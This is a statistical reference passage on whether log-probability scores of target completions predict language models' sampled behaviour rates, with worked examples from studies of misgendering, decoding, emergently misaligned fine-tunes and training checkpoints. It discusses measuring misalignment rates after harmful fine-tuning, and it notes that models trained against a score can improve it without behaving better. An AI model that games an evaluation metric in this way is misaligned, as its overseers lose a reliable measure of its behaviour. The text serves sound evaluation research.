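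Across prompts within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. The correlation was strongest on MATH500, where it was nearly perfect for one 8-billion-parameter base model. That coefficient was calculated from the averages of ten groups of answers, not from single answers. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations on every benchmark. Base models varied more, and on IFEval their correlations were negative, often strongly. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few examples of instruction-following, or may fail to distinguish likely completions from those that are likely but break the formatting rules.

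These correlations between probability and correctness varied little with the decoding method and more with accuracy. Across benchmarks, models and methods, they tended to be higher where more answers were correct ($r = 0.66$ for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones).

A correlation coefficient can hide the shape of a relationship, but accuracy that rises and then falls with a log-probability threshold is weak evidence that the relationship is curved. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) classified answers as correct if their log-probability exceeded a threshold. Accuracy rose as the threshold approached −2.5, levelled off, and fell once the threshold passed −1.0. The paper interprets this as a non-linear relationship between probability and quality. However, raising the threshold reclassifies the answers just above it as wrong, which lowers accuracy whenever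 most of those answers are right. The same pattern would therefore be expected if correctness simply rose with log-probability.

For the within-prompt correlations, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.25. The coefficients were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. Prompts with more correct responses tended to have more positive coefficients, though the spread was large. The formula above predicts this pattern. If right and wrong answers are equally varied and the log-probabilities of a prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the correlation would be about +0.03 when 90% of responses are correct and −0.03 when 10% are. The formula is exact only at temperature 1, so at 0.25 it can explain the direction of the trend but not its size.

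A coefficient from 32 responses has a standard error of about 0.18. A wide spread around zero could therefore come from prompts that all have no correlation, or from a mixture of real positive and negative ones. Averaging over prompts helps to establish whether there is a consistent direction. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a suitable method, though for a different pair of variables (the length of a response and its average uncertainty per token). It computes a coefficient $\hat\rho_p$ for each prompt from $n_p$ responses and combines them on Fisher's scale:

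$$\bar z = \frac{\sum_p (n_p - 3)\operatorname{artanh}(\hat\rho_p)}{\sum_p (n_p - 3)}.$$

With 500 prompts and 32 responses each, $\bar z$ would have a standard error of about 0.008 if the true correlation were the same on every prompt. In practice, fewer prompts would be usable, because the coefficient is undefined when a prompt's responses are all right or all wrong.

The within-prompt correlation also bears on whether a model would do better if it favoured its more probable responses. Suppose the probabilities of complete texts are raised to a power $\alpha$ and renormalised, giving a distribution $p_\alpha$. For any property $f$ of a response, Zenn and Geiping show that

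$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(o)] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(o),\, L(o \mid x)\big).$$

If $f$ is a 0-or-1 label for correctness, raising $\alpha$ increases accuracy on prompts where correct responses are more probable than incorrect ones, and lowers it where they are less probable. Because the within-prompt correlations are centred on zero, there is no reason to expect a consistent gain in accuracy.

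The decoding results are consistent with this. Changing a method's settings almost always made the responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even with the best setting for each method, chosen after seeing the results, no method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks. When Zenn and Geiping took votes among repeated answers to the same question, weighting the votes by probability generally did worse than counting them equally. A researcher who saw only the positive correlation across prompts might have expected both the decoding methods and the weighted voting to improve accuracy.

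### Two ways to test for misgendering

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison this design requires, because it measures the same behaviour both by scoring controlled text and by labelling free generations. The study tested whether six models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families use the wrong pronoun for a person after the text has established the right one. The pronouns were he, she, they and xe.

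In their probability-based test, a sentence about the person has a blank where a pronoun belongs. The researchers fill the blank with each of the four pronouns and record which version has the highest probability per token. In the generation-based test, the model continues a text about the person, and the first pronoun it writes determines the label. A continuation with no pronoun counts as correct.

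Two of their datasets, MISGENDERED and RUFF, contained sentences with blanks. To turn these into prompts for generation, the researchers cut each sentence off before the blank, or filled the blank with the correct pronoun and let the model continue. The third dataset, TANGO, contained prompts for generation. For the probability-based version, they rewrote the model's own continuation with each of the four pronouns.

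The two tests gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances overall, and on 24.2% for the pronoun xe. The researchers also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is Pearson's coefficient for two yes/no variables, separately for each model and pronoun. For the first two datasets, the ranges below use the sentences cut off before the blank.

| Dataset | Source of the scored sentences | Lowest MCC | Highest MCC |
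|---|---|---|---|
| MISGENDERED | written templates | −0.05 | 0.18 |
| RUFF | written templates | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| TANGO | the model's own continuations | 0.40 | 0.76 |

On MISGENDERED, all but one of the 23 coefficients are below 0.08. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models would be unlikely to generate the written templates, which makes those templates doubtful evidence about what the models write. But the agreement on TANGO is partly a result of the study design, because the scored sentence is the same text that was labelled. Everything after the pronoun was also generated with that pronoun in place, so it may favour the model's original choice. The researchers acknowledge that the two measurements are not independent. They sampled five continuations per prompt, so comparing the score from one continuation with the label from another could separate these explanations.

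The agreement statistics use only the first of the five generations, to separate differences between instances from sampling variation. This makes the label noisier than necessary, but the noise is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the datasets, since TANGO's coefficients also use a single generation.

The automatic labels also have errors. Two of the researchers checked 2,400 generations for the MISGENDERED and RUFF datasets by hand, 50 for each combination of model, pronoun and dataset. They agreed on 96% of a shared sample of 200, but for many models the automatic labels agreed with theirs less often than that. The automatic method missed wrong pronouns later in the text and counted pronouns that referred to someone else. Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation. The probability-based test can't detect this because it only compares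 pronouns. A log-probability margin has the same limitation when the model usually writes something that resembles neither completion.

### High agreement without correlation

If two tests conflict on 20.2% of instances, they agree on 79.8%, which sounds respectable next to an MCC near zero. Both can be true when almost all outcomes are the same. Suppose each test marks a share $p$ of instances as correct, and their results are unrelated. They will still agree on a share

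$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

of instances. This is 80% when $p$ is 0.89 and 98% when it is 0.99. The overall figure of 79.8% combines datasets with very different coefficients, so it isn't itself evidence that the tests are unrelated, but it shows how little raw agreement can establish.

Subramonian and colleagues attribute the near-zero coefficients on MISGENDERED to this imbalance. Imbalance explains why raw agreement is so much higher than the correlation, but it does not by itself make the correlation near zero. If both tests flagged the same 1% of instances, the MCC would be 1.

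Imbalance can also limit the coefficient or make it undefined. If one test flags 1% of instances and the other flags 20%, the MCC cannot exceed 0.20, even if the second test flags everything the first does. If one test flags nothing, the coefficient is undefined, as happened for Mixtral-8x22B with the pronoun xe.

A third cause is range restriction, which means that the chosen prompts differ too little for a correlation to show. On prompts that almost never elicit the behaviour, the true rates are nearly identical, and noise accounts for most of the variation in the observed ones. The same thing happens when the scores cover a narrow range. If $\rho$ is the correlation in a wide set of prompts, and a narrower set has scores with $u$ times the standard deviation, the correlation in the narrower set is

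$$\rho_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2(u^2 - 1)}},$$

provided the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread of scores is halved, and to 0.32 when it is a quarter as large.

A researcher can also inflate the correlation by using a wider range of prompts. If half the prompts ask for recipes and half ask for instructions to make a weapon, a score that only separates the two groups may correlate strongly with the rate of harmful answers. It could still be useless for ranking the weapons prompts, where a ranking would matter. Researchers should therefore draw prompts from the range where they intend to use the score, and report the spread of both scores and rates. Selecting prompts by their scores affects the regression slope less than the correlation, so the slope is easier to compare between studies.

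### Difficulty, length and topic

A property of the prompt can create a correlation between the score and the label by influencing both. Question difficulty probably does this in Zenn and Geiping's results. Easier questions tend to get answers that are more predictable and more often correct. Difficulty is the same for all responses to one question, which would explain why the correlation mostly disappears within prompts.

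Length could also explain the correlation, since harder questions may need longer answers, and longer answers have lower summed log-probabilities. Zenn and Geiping repeated the across-prompt analysis with the average log-probability per token and found little change in the Spearman coefficients, so length alone is unlikely to explain the correlation.

For propensities, topic may be the most important common cause. A prompt about explosives makes the vocabulary of a harmful target more probable and may also make the judge more likely to flag an answer. The score could then correlate with the judged rate across topics even if it cannot rank prompts about the same topic.

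If a researcher can measure the common cause $z$, such as the number of tokens in the target, a partial correlation removes its linear effect:

$$\rho_{sr \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{sr} - \rho_{sz}\,\rho_{rz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sz}^2)(1-\rho_{rz}^2)}}.$$

If the score and the rate correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with length at −0.7, the partial correlation controlling for length is only 0.02. To control for topic, the researcher can subtract the topic's average from each prompt's score and rate, then correlate what is left. Difficulty is harder to measure. The success rate of other models on the same questions can serve as a proxy, but an imperfect proxy removes only part of the effect of difficulty.

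Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. If a company wants to find its riskiest prompts, a score that works by detecting dangerous topics is still useful, and the unadjusted correlation describes how well it works. If researchers claim that the score measures the model's tendency to misbehave, the correlation should remain after the adjustment. Researchers should not adjust for a consequence of the behaviour, such as the length of the sampled answer. Refusals are often short, so holding length fixed would remove much of the difference they want to explain.

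Scoring several candidate answers to the same prompt removes the effects of difficulty and topic, but some candidates are still more common as text. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to measure how well log-probabilities separated correct candidates from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on IFEval, with candidates written by GPT-4o mini, the raw log-probability reached only 57.5%. In one example, a short, generic email scored higher than one that followed the instructions.

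They then subtracted the log-probability of the same text without the prompt:

$$s_{\text{adj}}(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y).$$

The correction raised the AUROC on IFEval to 81.0%. The improvement was smaller on programming problems with a larger Gemma model, from 65.7% to 72.9%. But on the same problems, the correction lowered the correlation between the score and the model's own yes/no verdicts on the candidates from 0.34 to 0.22.

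These labels also concern correctness, and the case for subtraction is less clear for a propensity. If every prompt uses the same target, $\log p(y)$ is a constant and subtracting it changes nothing. If each prompt has its own target, some targets will use more common phrases than others, and subtraction can remove that difference. But a model may show a behaviour more often because the behaviour has a common phrasing, and subtraction then removes something that affects the real rate. Researchers can report the correlation with and without subtraction to show how much it depends on this choice.

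### Confidence intervals based on prompts

Generations from the same prompt share a score and a behaviour rate, so they do not provide independent evidence about how the two are related. Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts with 20 generations each and correlates the score with the label across all 2,000 rows. Treating the rows as independent gives a standard error of about 0.022. If the score and the behaviour are in fact unrelated, the correct variance is larger by a factor known as the design effect:

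$$D = 1 + (k-1)\,\rho_s\,\rho_b,$$

where $k$ is the number of rows per prompt, $\rho_s$ the correlation between two scores from the same prompt and $\rho_b$ the correlation between two labels from the same prompt. For a fixed target, $\rho_s$ is 1. If the rates follow the earlier Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, $\rho_b$ is 1/6, so $D$ is about 4.2 and the standard error should be 0.046. A test at the 5% level that ignored this would find a significant correlation about a third of the time when there was none.

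Using one observed rate per prompt avoids the mistake, but yes/no data and uneven rates can still make the standard formulas inaccurate. A bootstrap over prompts, which Haseeb and Tahir used to compare misalignment rates, also works for a correlation. Each prompt drawn keeps its score and all its labels, and the middle 95% of the recomputed correlations form the interval. Any adjustment for length or topic has to be repeated in every resample. Also resampling the generations within each prompt would count the sampling noise twice, because the observed rates already contain it.

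Sometimes the prompts are not independent. For MISGENDERED, Subramonian and colleagues made 750 templates per pronoun by inserting 15 different names into each of 50 sentences. The 95% intervals for their coefficients extend about 0.07 either side, as expected for 750 independent instances. If the results for two versions of the same sentence correlated at 0.5 in each test, the design effect would be 4.5 and the intervals should extend about 0.15 either side. Most of the coefficients were already indistinguishable from zero, but with the wider intervals the data would be compatible with larger correlations than the published intervals allow.

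In such cases, the researcher should resample the 50 sentences and keep all 15 versions of each one together. The same applies to paraphrases of one question and to option pairs presented in both orders. The researcher should also resample by prompt when averaging within-prompt coefficients, because the standard error of $\bar z$ given earlier ignores real differences between prompts.

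## Correlation across different models

Developers and auditors often need to know which of several models is most likely to misbehave. A log-probability score that ranked models correctly could replace much of the sampling and labelling needed to find out. To test a score, a researcher gives every model the same prompts and correlates the models' average scores with their average observed rates of misbehaviour. A study with 20 models, 200 prompts and ten generations per prompt produces 40,000 labels, but the correlation has only 20 data points, one per model. Evidence from within one model can't replace this test, as the invented table of three models in the first section shows.

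### Making scores comparable

The tokenizer, the prompt format and the model's general level of confidence can differ between models, but they are the same for every score from a single model.

Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, fine-tuned four models to answer in Nepali written with Latin letters and counted the tokens in 1,000 reference answers. Gemma 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produced 2.72 tokens per word, and Qwen2.5's produced 3.00. At these rates, if both models gave a 100-word text a log-probability of −400 nats, the length-normalised score (log-probability divided by token count) would be −1.47 for Gemma and −1.33 for Qwen, although the text is equally probable under both.

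Pant and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. Most Latin letters take one byte each, whichever model reads them. With $B_i$ the length of target $i$ in bytes, the number of bits per byte is

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{\sum_i L(y_i \mid x_i)}{\ln 2\,\sum_i B_i},$$

and lower values mean more probable text. A margin between completions of different lengths can use the same denominator:

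$$m_B(x) = \frac{L(y^{+} \mid x)}{B^{+}} - \frac{L(y^{-} \mid x)}{B^{-}}.$$

A summed log-probability doesn't need this correction, because it covers the whole text however the tokenizer splits it. The problem arises only when a researcher divides the sum by a length that varies between models.

Prompt formats are harder to standardise. A chat template is the set of markers placed around the user's message and the model's reply. Each model family has its own, and models without chat training have none. Pant and colleagues scored the same answers before fine-tuning, once after a standard instruction template and once after the bare instruction. Removing the template raised the bits per byte by 0.03 to 0.06 across models. The gaps between neighbouring models after fine-tuning were no larger, at 0.02 to 0.05. The order of the models was the same with both prompts, but scoring some models with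 a template and others without one could easily have changed it. The safest choice is usually the template each model uses in practice, for both the score and the generations.

Post-training can also change a model's overall confidence. It often concentrates probability on fewer responses, which lowers the log-probability of text from other sources and can exaggerate the differences between texts. A base model might give two completions −100 and −120 nats, while its post-trained version gives them −150 and −180. The margin grows from 20 to 30 nats, although both models would almost never write either completion. Neither taking a margin nor dividing by bytes removes this difference in scale.

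Counting the prompts on which the margin is positive would remove the scale, but it discards most of the information. Haseeb and Tahir counted how many of their fixed pairs moved towards the misaligned answer after each of three harmful fine-tunes. The results were 50, 50 and 49 out of 50 on one set of pairs, and nine out of ten for every model on another, so the counts are too similar to rank the models. A researcher could instead divide each model's average margin by the standard deviation of its margins on control pairs unrelated to the behaviour. This assumes the model is equally overconfident on both kinds of text.

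Haseeb and Tahir subtract the original model's score from the score of each fine-tune. This doesn't affect their comparison across models, because all three fine-tunes started from the same model and they subtract the same number from each. If the starting models differed, the resulting score would measure what fine-tuning changed, and the researcher should correlate it with the change in the behaviour rate.

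### What a few models can show

When there are few models, the correlation has a large uncertainty even if the scores are perfectly comparable. The table uses Fisher's transformation to give the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.9, assuming the models are independent. The last column gives the smallest correlation that would differ significantly from zero.

| Models | 95% interval for $r = 0.9$ | Smallest significant $r$ |
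|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.28 |

More prompts or generations would measure each point more accurately, but these intervals already treat the points as exact. Rank correlations have the same limitation, because a score unrelated to the behaviour would by chance rank three models perfectly one time in six, and four models one time in 24.

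Pant and colleagues provide a real example with four models, though they measured text quality rather than a behaviour rate. They compared the bits per byte of the reference answers with chrF++, which measures how much wording a generated answer shares with its reference.

| Model | Bits per byte (lower is better) | chrF++ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 31.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.779 | 30.51 |
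| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.821 | 30.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.842 | 29.02 |

With the sign of bits per byte reversed, these averages correlate at 0.82. With four models, the 95% interval runs from −0.67 to almost 1, so the correlation establishes very little. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative because each uses the same 1,000 test items. Llama-3.2-3B gave the references clearly higher probability than Qwen2.5-3B in all three training runs, but the two were not detectably different on chrF++ or any other measure of their generated text. Among the three smaller models, Qwen and Gemma differed most in their generated text, although the gap in bits per byte between them was half as large as the gap between Llama and Qwen.

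A small set of models also makes it easy to find a high correlation by trying several scores. Testing ten unrelated scores on eight models gives about a 40% chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold. The risk is lower for the summed, per-token and per-byte scores and the margin, because they are related to each other, but the researcher should still choose one before looking at the rates.

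### Three models with misaligned fine-tuning

Haseeb and Tahir publish both a score and a misalignment rate for their medical, financial and sports models but do not correlate the two, so the correlations in this table are calculated from their figures. The shift is the average change in the per-token margin from the original model, in nats. They used the 50 discovery pairs to search for attention heads involved in misalignment, and the ten validation pairs are separate.

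| | Medical | Financial | Sports | Correlation with the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment rate, 168 prompts | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% | |
| Shift, discovery pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.75 |
| Shift, validation pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 | 1.00 |

The near-perfect correlation depends on a gap of 0.006 nats per token, since the medical and sports models have the same validation shift. Neither correlation is good evidence of a relationship. If the two measurements were unrelated and followed bell curves, three models would give a correlation of at least 0.75, positive or negative, 46% of the time.

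The scores and these rates also come from different prompts. Haseeb and Tahir report both measurements for nine further prompts. The average margins are −0.009, 0.013 and −0.022 for the medical, financial and sports models, and they correlate at 0.82 with the misalignment rates given earlier (38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%). But the margins vary far more between prompts than between models, ranging from about −0.4 to 0.6 across prompts. The financial model's average margin exceeds the medical model's by 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.04. Excluding one prompt, about AI, from the margins while keeping the rates the same makes the medical and financial margins almost equal and lowers the correlation to about 0.25.

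The correlation is also uncertain because the medical model wrote both target completions in every pair, which may favour that model's style, as Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge. If this raised the model's discovery shift by 0.03 nats per token, removing that advantage would increase the correlation from 0.75 to 0.99. The bias could equally have lowered the shift. Measuring its size would require targets from several writers or from a model outside the comparison.

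### Models from the same family

The intervals above assume that each model provides independent evidence. But models from one family usually share training data, a tokenizer and much of their post-training, so they tend to have similar scores and behaviour. The design effect from the previous section, with families in place of prompts, gives a rough estimate of how much information this loses. If twelve models come from three families of four, and the correlation within families is 0.8 for both scores and rates, the design effect is 2.9, so the twelve models are about as informative as four independent ones.

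Subramonian and colleagues found signs that how often probability-based and generation-based tests of misgendering conflict depends on the model family. For each combination of six models and four pronouns, they fitted a Beta distribution to the chance of a conflict on each instance. On the MISGENDERED dataset, the fitted values clustered by family and not by size, except for the pronoun xe. The Llama models' two tests conflicted almost every time on some instances and almost never on others, while conflicts were mostly rare for the OLMo models. On TANGO, where the scored sentences came from the models' own continuations, the family clusters did not appear. Six models from three families are too few to establish how general this is, but the MISGENDERED result suggests that the relationship between a score and a behaviour may depend on the family.

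A bootstrap that resamples whole model families accounts for the dependence between models in the same family, but it works poorly when there are few families. With three families, 11% of the resamples contain the same family three times, and only 22% contain all three. Using one data point per family is simpler, but it leaves only three points.

It can also be unclear which models belong to the same family. Llama-3.2-3B learned partly from the output probabilities of larger Llama models, and developers sometimes train a model on text generated by another company's model. The three fine-tunes in Haseeb and Tahir are extremely closely related, since they share a starting model and almost the same training settings. At most, they can show whether a score responds to differences in the fine-tuning data.

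A stricter test is to leave out one family, fit a regression of the rate on the score using the others, and predict the rates for the missing family. The researcher repeats this for each family. The predictions should at least be more accurate than using the average rate of the other families as the prediction. The three fine-tunes are not separate families, but doing the same calculation with their discovery shifts shows how a fairly high correlation can accompany useless predictions.

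| Model left out | Predicted from the score | Average of the other two | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.8% | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| Financial | 26.5% | 27.0% | 34.5% |
| Sports | 14.1% | 30.7% | 27.3% |

The score produces the larger error every time, although it correlates with the rate at 0.75. A line fitted to two points is unstable, so a real study would need several families for a fair test. Even then, success on today's families would not guarantee that the relationship holds for a new family trained in a different way.

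### Capability and safety training

A score and a behaviour rate can also rise together because both depend on a broader property of the model, such as its capability. A more capable model tends to give higher probability to any well-written text, including a harmful target. It may also produce more harmful answers that are coherent or accurate enough for a judge to count. The two Llama models, which share a tokenizer, show part of this pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the Nepali references higher probability than the 3-billion-parameter model did, and its answers were slightly closer to those references.

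Safety training can produce a positive correlation in the same way, by making harmful targets less probable and refusals more common. The score might still identify the most heavily safety-trained models, but it could fail to separate two models with similar amounts of safety training, which may be the comparison that matters. A judge whose error rates differ between models can be another common cause.

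A researcher who has a benchmark result for each model can use the partial correlation described earlier to adjust for capability. Suppose the score, the behaviour rate and the benchmark all correlate with each other at 0.9. The partial correlation between score and rate is then 0.47. With eight models, its 95% interval runs from −0.43 to 0.90, which is too wide to show whether score and rate are related after adjusting for capability.

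Adjusting for an imperfect measure of capability also removes only part of capability's effect. Suppose true capability correlates at 0.9 with both the score and the rate, which are otherwise unrelated. The score and the rate will then correlate at 0.81. Adjusting for a benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 gives a partial correlation of 0.46, when the right answer is zero. Safety training is even harder to adjust for, because developers rarely publish how much they did and it has no natural unit. For many harmful behaviours, using refusal rates as a proxy for safety training would remove what the score is supposed to predict, because a refusal is the absence of the behaviour.

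Researchers can avoid the capability problem by fine-tuning one starting model on different data. Haseeb and Tahir's medical, financial and sports models answered 22, 20 and 22 of 30 questions correctly on a mathematics test, so capability probably explains little of the difference in their misalignment rates. Such studies can be large; Domingues and colleagues evaluated 104 combinations of model and dataset. But the results apply to fine-tunes of the chosen models, and may not apply to models from different developers.

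Researchers can also modify each model and compare it with its own earlier state, which largely cancels out the effects of model family and general capability. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced five attention heads in each fine-tuned model, the misalignment rate fell by 38.2 percentage points in the financial model, 30.6 in the sports model and 16.0 in the medical model. In a separate test on ten other prompts, they set the outputs of the same heads to zero, and the models' margins fell by 0.148, 0.110 and 0.066 nats per token, respectively. Across the three models, the two sets of changes correlate at 0.99.

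Altering random heads in the same layers had much less effect on the margins and no consistent effect on the rates, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results. This evidence is more persuasive than the correlation across the unaltered models because both measures responded to changes to the same components. However, it comes from three models, and the two tests used different prompts and interventions. Haseeb and Tahir also selected the targeted heads for their contribution to an internal pattern associated with misaligned answers, so changes to other parts of a model might affect the score and the behaviour differently.

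### The choice of models

An across-model correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes, and adding one very different model can make a weak relationship look strong. The original model in Haseeb and Tahir's study has a shift of zero by definition. Its misalignment rate was probably close to zero, since a harmless medical fine-tune of it produced no misaligned answers in 112 generations. Adding a fourth point with a shift and a rate of zero raises the correlation for the discovery pairs from 0.75 to 0.99. The score would then separate the original model from the three misaligned ones, but it would rank those three no better than before.

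*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) reports a case in which additional models had the opposite effect. The paper studies diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability that such a model produces a given text usually cannot be computed, so researchers sample texts from it and score them with a separate model, GPT-2 Large. The score, called generative perplexity, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values mean the text is more predictable to GPT-2 Large.

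Franca and Tong compared 16 text generators. Twelve were trained models, including one that writes from left to right. They built the other four without training, to show that nonsense can get a good perplexity. One of these repeats the 400 most common tokens in the same order, starting with a comma and "the". Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of human-written web text, and only one generator, a trained model, did better, at 19.3. They also had Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large language model, compare pairs of texts, and converted its judgments into a quality rating for each generator, which placed the repeating generator last.

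Spearman's correlation between low perplexity and the judge's ratings was 0.46 across all 16 generators and 0.90 across the twelve trained ones. Much of the difference comes from the repeating generator. Leaving out only that one raises the correlation to 0.72, according to the published figures. In a single-model study, restricting the range of prompts usually weakens a correlation, but restricting the set of models strengthened it here because the excluded models had been designed to break the relationship.

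The correlation also depended on the judge. Perplexity correlates at 0.90 with Nemotron's ratings, but at only 0.67 with a DeepSeek judge's ratings and 0.66 with those of human raters, who compared short extracts from the twelve trained models. The model with the best perplexity ranked third among the trained models with Nemotron and ninth with the human raters. This doesn't show that Nemotron was wrong, because the human raters saw only the first 35 words of each text, while the judges read whole texts.

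Unlike the other scores in this reference, generative perplexity is computed by an outside model from sampled text. The correlation of 0.90 therefore does not directly support scoring fixed targets with the tested model's own probabilities. However, the choice of models affects the correlation for any score. The correlations of 0.46 and 0.90 describe different sets of generators, so neither holds in general. The result for the twelve is the better guide for comparing ordinary trained models.

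The full set becomes more relevant once developers select or train models to improve the score, because models are then more likely to improve their scores without behaving better. For example, training a model to lower its log-probability margin might only teach it to avoid the wording of the targets. Researchers can test for this by including some models trained directly against the score and checking whether their behaviour rates fall too.

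## Correlation across training checkpoints

Checkpoints from one training run share a tokenizer, prompt format and architecture, which differ between models. If a log-probability score tracked the behaviour rate during training, a developer could compute the score every few hundred steps and generate text only when the score changed.

To measure correlation across training checkpoints, a researcher scores the same target completions and labels new answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint. With ten checkpoints, 200 prompts and ten generations per prompt, the researcher needs 20,000 labels to get ten data points.

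A shift in the model's style during training can still alter both the target's share of the behaviour's probability and the judge's error rates. A provider might also update a hosted judge halfway through the study, but labelling all the generations together at the end, in random order, removes this problem. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is another possible confounder because many training schedules lower it over time. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, held it constant after a short warm-up so that their checkpoints would be comparable.

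### Correlation between unrelated trends

The main difficulty is that any two quantities that drift over time will correlate, whether or not they are related. *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives a famous example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95.

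Suppose that over ten checkpoints a score $s_t$ and a behaviour rate $r_t$, in suitable units, each rise by one unit per checkpoint, with independent noise of variance 1:

$$s_t = t + e_t, \qquad r_t = t + u_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 10.$$

The numbers from 1 to 10 have a variance of 9.17, which both series share. The expected correlation is therefore roughly

$$\frac{9.17}{9.17 + 1} \approx 0.90,$$

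although the noise in one series has nothing to do with the noise in the other. A standard significance test, which assumes independent data points, would give a p-value of about 0.0004.

The same problem occurs without a steady trend. If two unrelated series each wander at random, with every value equal to the previous one plus a random step, their correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.5 however many checkpoints there are. Saving checkpoints more often does not help, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. If the correlation between neighbouring values is $a$ in one series and $b$ in the other, and it fades steadily with distance, $n$ checkpoints are worth approximately

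$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}$$

independent ones. For ten checkpoints with $a = b = 0.8$, this is 2.2.

### Differencing, seeds and control runs

One remedy is to correlate the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the levels. In the example, the change in the score is

$$s_t - s_{t-1} = 1 + e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

The trend adds the same 1 to every change, so it has no effect on the correlation. The remaining variation is unrelated noise, so the expected correlation is zero. But with only nine changes, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.4, so one run is not enough to reliably distinguish a real correlation of 0.5 from none.

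Differencing also makes sampling noise more important. With 400 generations per checkpoint and a behaviour rate near 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for each observed rate and 2.1 points for the change between two checkpoints. If the true changes vary with a standard deviation of one point, the observed changes have a reliability of only 0.18, and a true correlation of 0.8 between the changes would appear as 0.34.

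Differencing also discards the trend, even when the trend is real evidence. Harmful training data might steadily raise both the score and the misalignment rate without matching fluctuations. More training runs can help show whether the two trends are connected.

Some of these runs can differ only in their random seed, which changes the order of the data and sometimes the initial weights. Averaging the curves over seeds makes the problem worse, because it reduces noise but keeps the trend. With three seeds, the expected correlation in the example rises from 0.90 to 0.96. The researcher should instead subtract the average over seeds at each checkpoint from each run's score and rate, then correlate the differences. This tests whether runs that score above average at a checkpoint also misbehave more often than average. Three seeds and ten checkpoints give 30 pairs of differences, but a run that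 is above average at one checkpoint is usually above average at the next, so the 30 pairs provide little more evidence than one pair from each run.

A control run starts from the same model and trains for the same number of steps, but on harmless data. Subtracting its curves removes the drift that any fine-tuning would cause. The remaining differences can still contain unrelated trends, so it helps to have several runs in which the behaviour should change by different amounts or in different directions.

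*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) is a good template for such a design. Its four 6.9-billion-parameter language models differed only in how much text about AI was in their training data and whether that text showed AI systems behaving well or badly. All four then received the same post-training. On two-option questions about safety scenarios, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time before post-training, while the model given extra stories of well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Post-training lowered the rate in the most misaligned models but raised it slightly in the best-behaved one.

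A score that measures this tendency should reproduce both movements, while drift caused by post-training itself would probably go in the same direction in every run. The compute required is a serious obstacle, since each of the original training runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Control runs for a fine-tuning study need far less compute.

### Eight base models and three kinds of coefficient

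*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compared generative tests with tests that take less compute during pretraining. It used five to nine checkpoints from each of eight base models with one to seven billion parameters: three Pythia models, three OLMo models, Amber and Crystal. The generative tests covered mathematics (GSM8K), factual questions (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD) and programming in six languages (HumanEval).

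Each test was rewritten in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, a model answered correctly if it gave the right option a higher length-normalised probability than the wrong ones. The wrong options were either answers to other questions or plausible mistakes, most of them written by a Llama model. In the log-likelihood version, the score was the summed log-probability of all the correct answers. The rewritten tests were on average more than 35 times faster than generation.

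The table gives three coefficients for each comparison. The within-run value is Pearson's coefficient, computed over each model's checkpoints and then averaged across models. The pooled value uses all the checkpoints together. The ranking value is a Spearman correlation across models, after averaging each model's results over its checkpoints.

| Generative test | Replacement | Within-run | Pooled | Ranking |
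|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | multiple choice, plausible errors | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | multiple choice, final number only | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | log-likelihood, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | log-likelihood, final number only | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | multiple choice, plausible errors | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
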